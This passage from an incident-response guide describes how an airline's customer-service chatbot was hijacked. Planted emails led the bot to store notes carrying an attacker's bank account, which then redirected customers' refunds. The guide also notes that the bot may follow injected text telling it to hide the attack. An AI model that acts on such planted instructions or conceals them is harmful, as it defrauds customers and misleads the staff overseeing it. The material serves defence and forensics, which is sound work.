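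Combining signs helps detect hijacks that individual signs would miss. In the refund case, the customer had asked for a refund and the amount was correct, so neither would have raised an alarm. A new bank account is also too common to be suspicious by itself. But the same new account on two unrelated customers' bookings is rare enough for the refund tool to hold the second payment until an employee has checked it. The attacker would still have received the first payment.

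### Why staff shouldn't rely on the bot's explanation

An employee might ask the bot why it paid that account. If the conversation is still open, the bot will answer from a context that contains the attacker's text, which may include an instruction to hide what happened. In a new conversation, the bot has no record of the old one, but it can still produce a plausible story. It might say that the customer gave it the account number in the chat, because that is how customers usually provide one.

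Questioning the bot can help staff work out where to look. If its answer mentions a saved preference, they can check the memory log. They should turn off the bot's tools before asking, because the question could set off the attacker's instructions again.

Using a second model to read the logs carries a similar risk, because the logs contain the injected text. The Coalition for Secure AI advises considering an isolated environment for this analysis. The second model should have no tools, and staff should use ordinary database searches to count payments and victims.

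### The order of response

Once staff have good reason to suspect a hijack, the airline should take these steps:

1. **Cut off the tools.** An employee turns off refunds, booking lookups and memory writes in the hosting code. The chat can go on answering questions from help articles, unless the answers themselves are doing harm.
2. **Revoke keys.** The security team cancels the keys the bot used. If someone may have changed the prompt or code, it also logs out every administrator and resets their passwords.
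3. **Preserve evidence.** Engineers copy the logs, memory, document index, prompt and running code before they change any of them.
4. **Find the write path.** Investigators work back from the harmful action to the text or edit that caused it, and close the route the attacker used.
5. **Restore the approved prompt and code.** Engineers check both against their hashes.
6. **Remove poisoned memory and documents.** Staff also reverse whatever the bot changed in other systems. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells responders to ask whether the assistant changed any records, permissions, configurations or content.
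7. **Retest.** Testers attack a copy of the repaired bot.
8. **Reopen in stages.** The tools that can do the most damage come back last.
9. **Tell those affected.** The full list of victims may take days to compile, but legal deadlines can start much earlier, so the lawyers should be involved from the first day.

Microsoft's guide puts containing an attack before investigating it, while the Coalition for Secure AI's guide calls for forensic copies before containment. The right order depends on whether the containment measure destroys evidence. Turning off the refund tool deletes nothing, so it should not wait for a copy. Wiping the bot's memory, which the Coalition also lists as containment, would destroy the best evidence in this case, so the memory should be copied first.

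### Why a restart doesn't remove the note

Restarting the bot stops its running programs but doesn't erase the database that holds the customer's note, so the note will re-enter the context when she next starts a conversation.

Changing the model doesn't help either, because the new model would receive the same note alongside her genuine preferences. Even a model that resists injections very well might use the note, because this memory is meant to hold details like a customer's preferred bank account. Restoring the system prompt wouldn't help, since the attacker never changed it.

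### Finding the other victims

Staff start with the one payment they know about and search outwards.

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Refunds to the account in the complaint | 6 refunds |
| Notes containing that account | 20 notes |
| Emails the bot had read before saving those notes | 20 emails that mention the account, in nearly the same words |
| All stored emails with similar wording | 60 emails, naming two different accounts |
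| Conversations in which the bot read one of the 60 | 41 conversations, 31 of which saved a note |
| Later conversations that loaded one of the 31 notes | 12 conversations, 9 of which sent a refund to the attacker |

If staff had stopped after the first search and corrected only those six customers' notes, they would have left 25 planted notes in place. Three of these had already redirected refunds to the second account.

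Only the fourth search needs the text of messages, and the airline already keeps those emails in its customers' files. A more careful attacker would have worded each email differently, so staff should also look for every note that contains payment details and came from a conversation in which the bot had read an outside email.

The attacker knew 60 customers' names and booking numbers. He may have got them from an earlier leak at the airline, which would be a second incident to investigate.

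### Removing the notes

The Coalition for Secure AI's procedure for poisoned memory is to block access to the affected part, send investigators a snapshot, confirm which entries are malicious, and then delete or relabel them. The airline would block the 31 notes and remove all 60 emails from the bot's search, including the 19 it hasn't read yet. Engineers also have to remove any copies of the emails held in the document index. They should close the 41 conversations that contain the emails too, because the emails' text would still be in the bot's context if a customer continued one of those conversations.

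Staff can also restore the whole memory to an earlier state. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* describes a security tool, built to OWASP's standard for agents, that can do this. Going back to 2 March would remove the planted notes, but it would also erase two months of customers' real preferences, and the emails would remain. A rollback makes more sense when staff can't tell which notes are false.

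None of this stops the attacker from sending another 60 emails. The airline still has to finish the refund tool's checks, so that the tool accepts a new bank account only from the form on the customer's account page. It also has to keep payment details out of memory. The airline could also show customers their saved notes on that page. Windows Central's *Microsoft warns attackers can secretly manipulate AI recommendations* reports Microsoft's advice to check what an assistant remembers and remove anything unfamiliar.

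### Retesting and reopening

Testers should send the attacker's emails, along with reworded versions, to a copy of the repaired bot several times each, since the model's behaviour varies. They should also put a false account into the memory by hand and confirm that the refund tool rejects it. Otherwise a clean result could just mean that the model didn't save the note this time.

Blocking the attacker's two account numbers helps in the first hour, but he can open a third account. Microsoft likewise treats block lists as a temporary measure while engineers work on a lasting fix.

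The airline can restore booking lookups first, then refunds to the original card, and finally refunds to bank accounts, with an employee approving each new account. Microsoft recommends monitoring closely for a time after each stage of a repair. The airline should monitor for months, because a planted note does nothing until the customer linked to it claims a refund.

### Telling those affected

The airline should refund the nine customers without waiting to recover the money from the thief. OWASP reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The chatbot's mistake didn't result from a hijack, but the case suggests that an airline can't easily avoid responsibility for what its bot does.

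The airline should contact all 60 customers, because a criminal has their names and booking numbers. The message should explain what happened, what the airline has corrected and how to check for missing refunds. It should come by email or post, since customers have little reason to trust an explanation from the bot.

The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have breach notification laws, and that the EU has separate rules for personal data, critical infrastructure and financial institutions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Altering personal data without permission can count as a breach even if nobody copied it, so the false notes may qualify. The airline should also tell its payment processor, which may be able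 to freeze the two accounts.

### How a response can fail

The first employee to suspect a hijack may have no authority to stop the bot. The Coalition for Secure AI's chart of responsibilities makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer responsible for doing it. The airline should name a commander and a deputy for every shift, and let the employee on duty turn off refunds without asking either. With a daily refund cap of $5,000, an attacker could take $10,000 over a weekend while staff looked for someone to approve the shutdown. A false alarm would only delay some refunds by a few hours.

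Such decisions belong in the airline's ordinary planning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, revised its general guidance to make incident response part of everyday risk management.

If the bot and the website's checkout share a payment key, revoking it stops ticket sales, so staff may hesitate while the thefts continue. Investigators also can't tell from a shared key which service made a payment. The bot should have its own key for each system, and staff should practise revoking one to find out what else stops working.

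Restoring a backup can restart the attack. Every copy of the memory made between the first planted note and the cleanup contains false accounts, and the copies of the support mailbox contain the emails. If a server fails in June and an engineer restores a copy from April, the bot will start redirecting refunds again, unless the refund tool now rejects those accounts. The airline should label the affected copies and separately store a list of the deleted notes and emails. After any restoration, a program should delete everything on that list before the bot reconnects to its memory.
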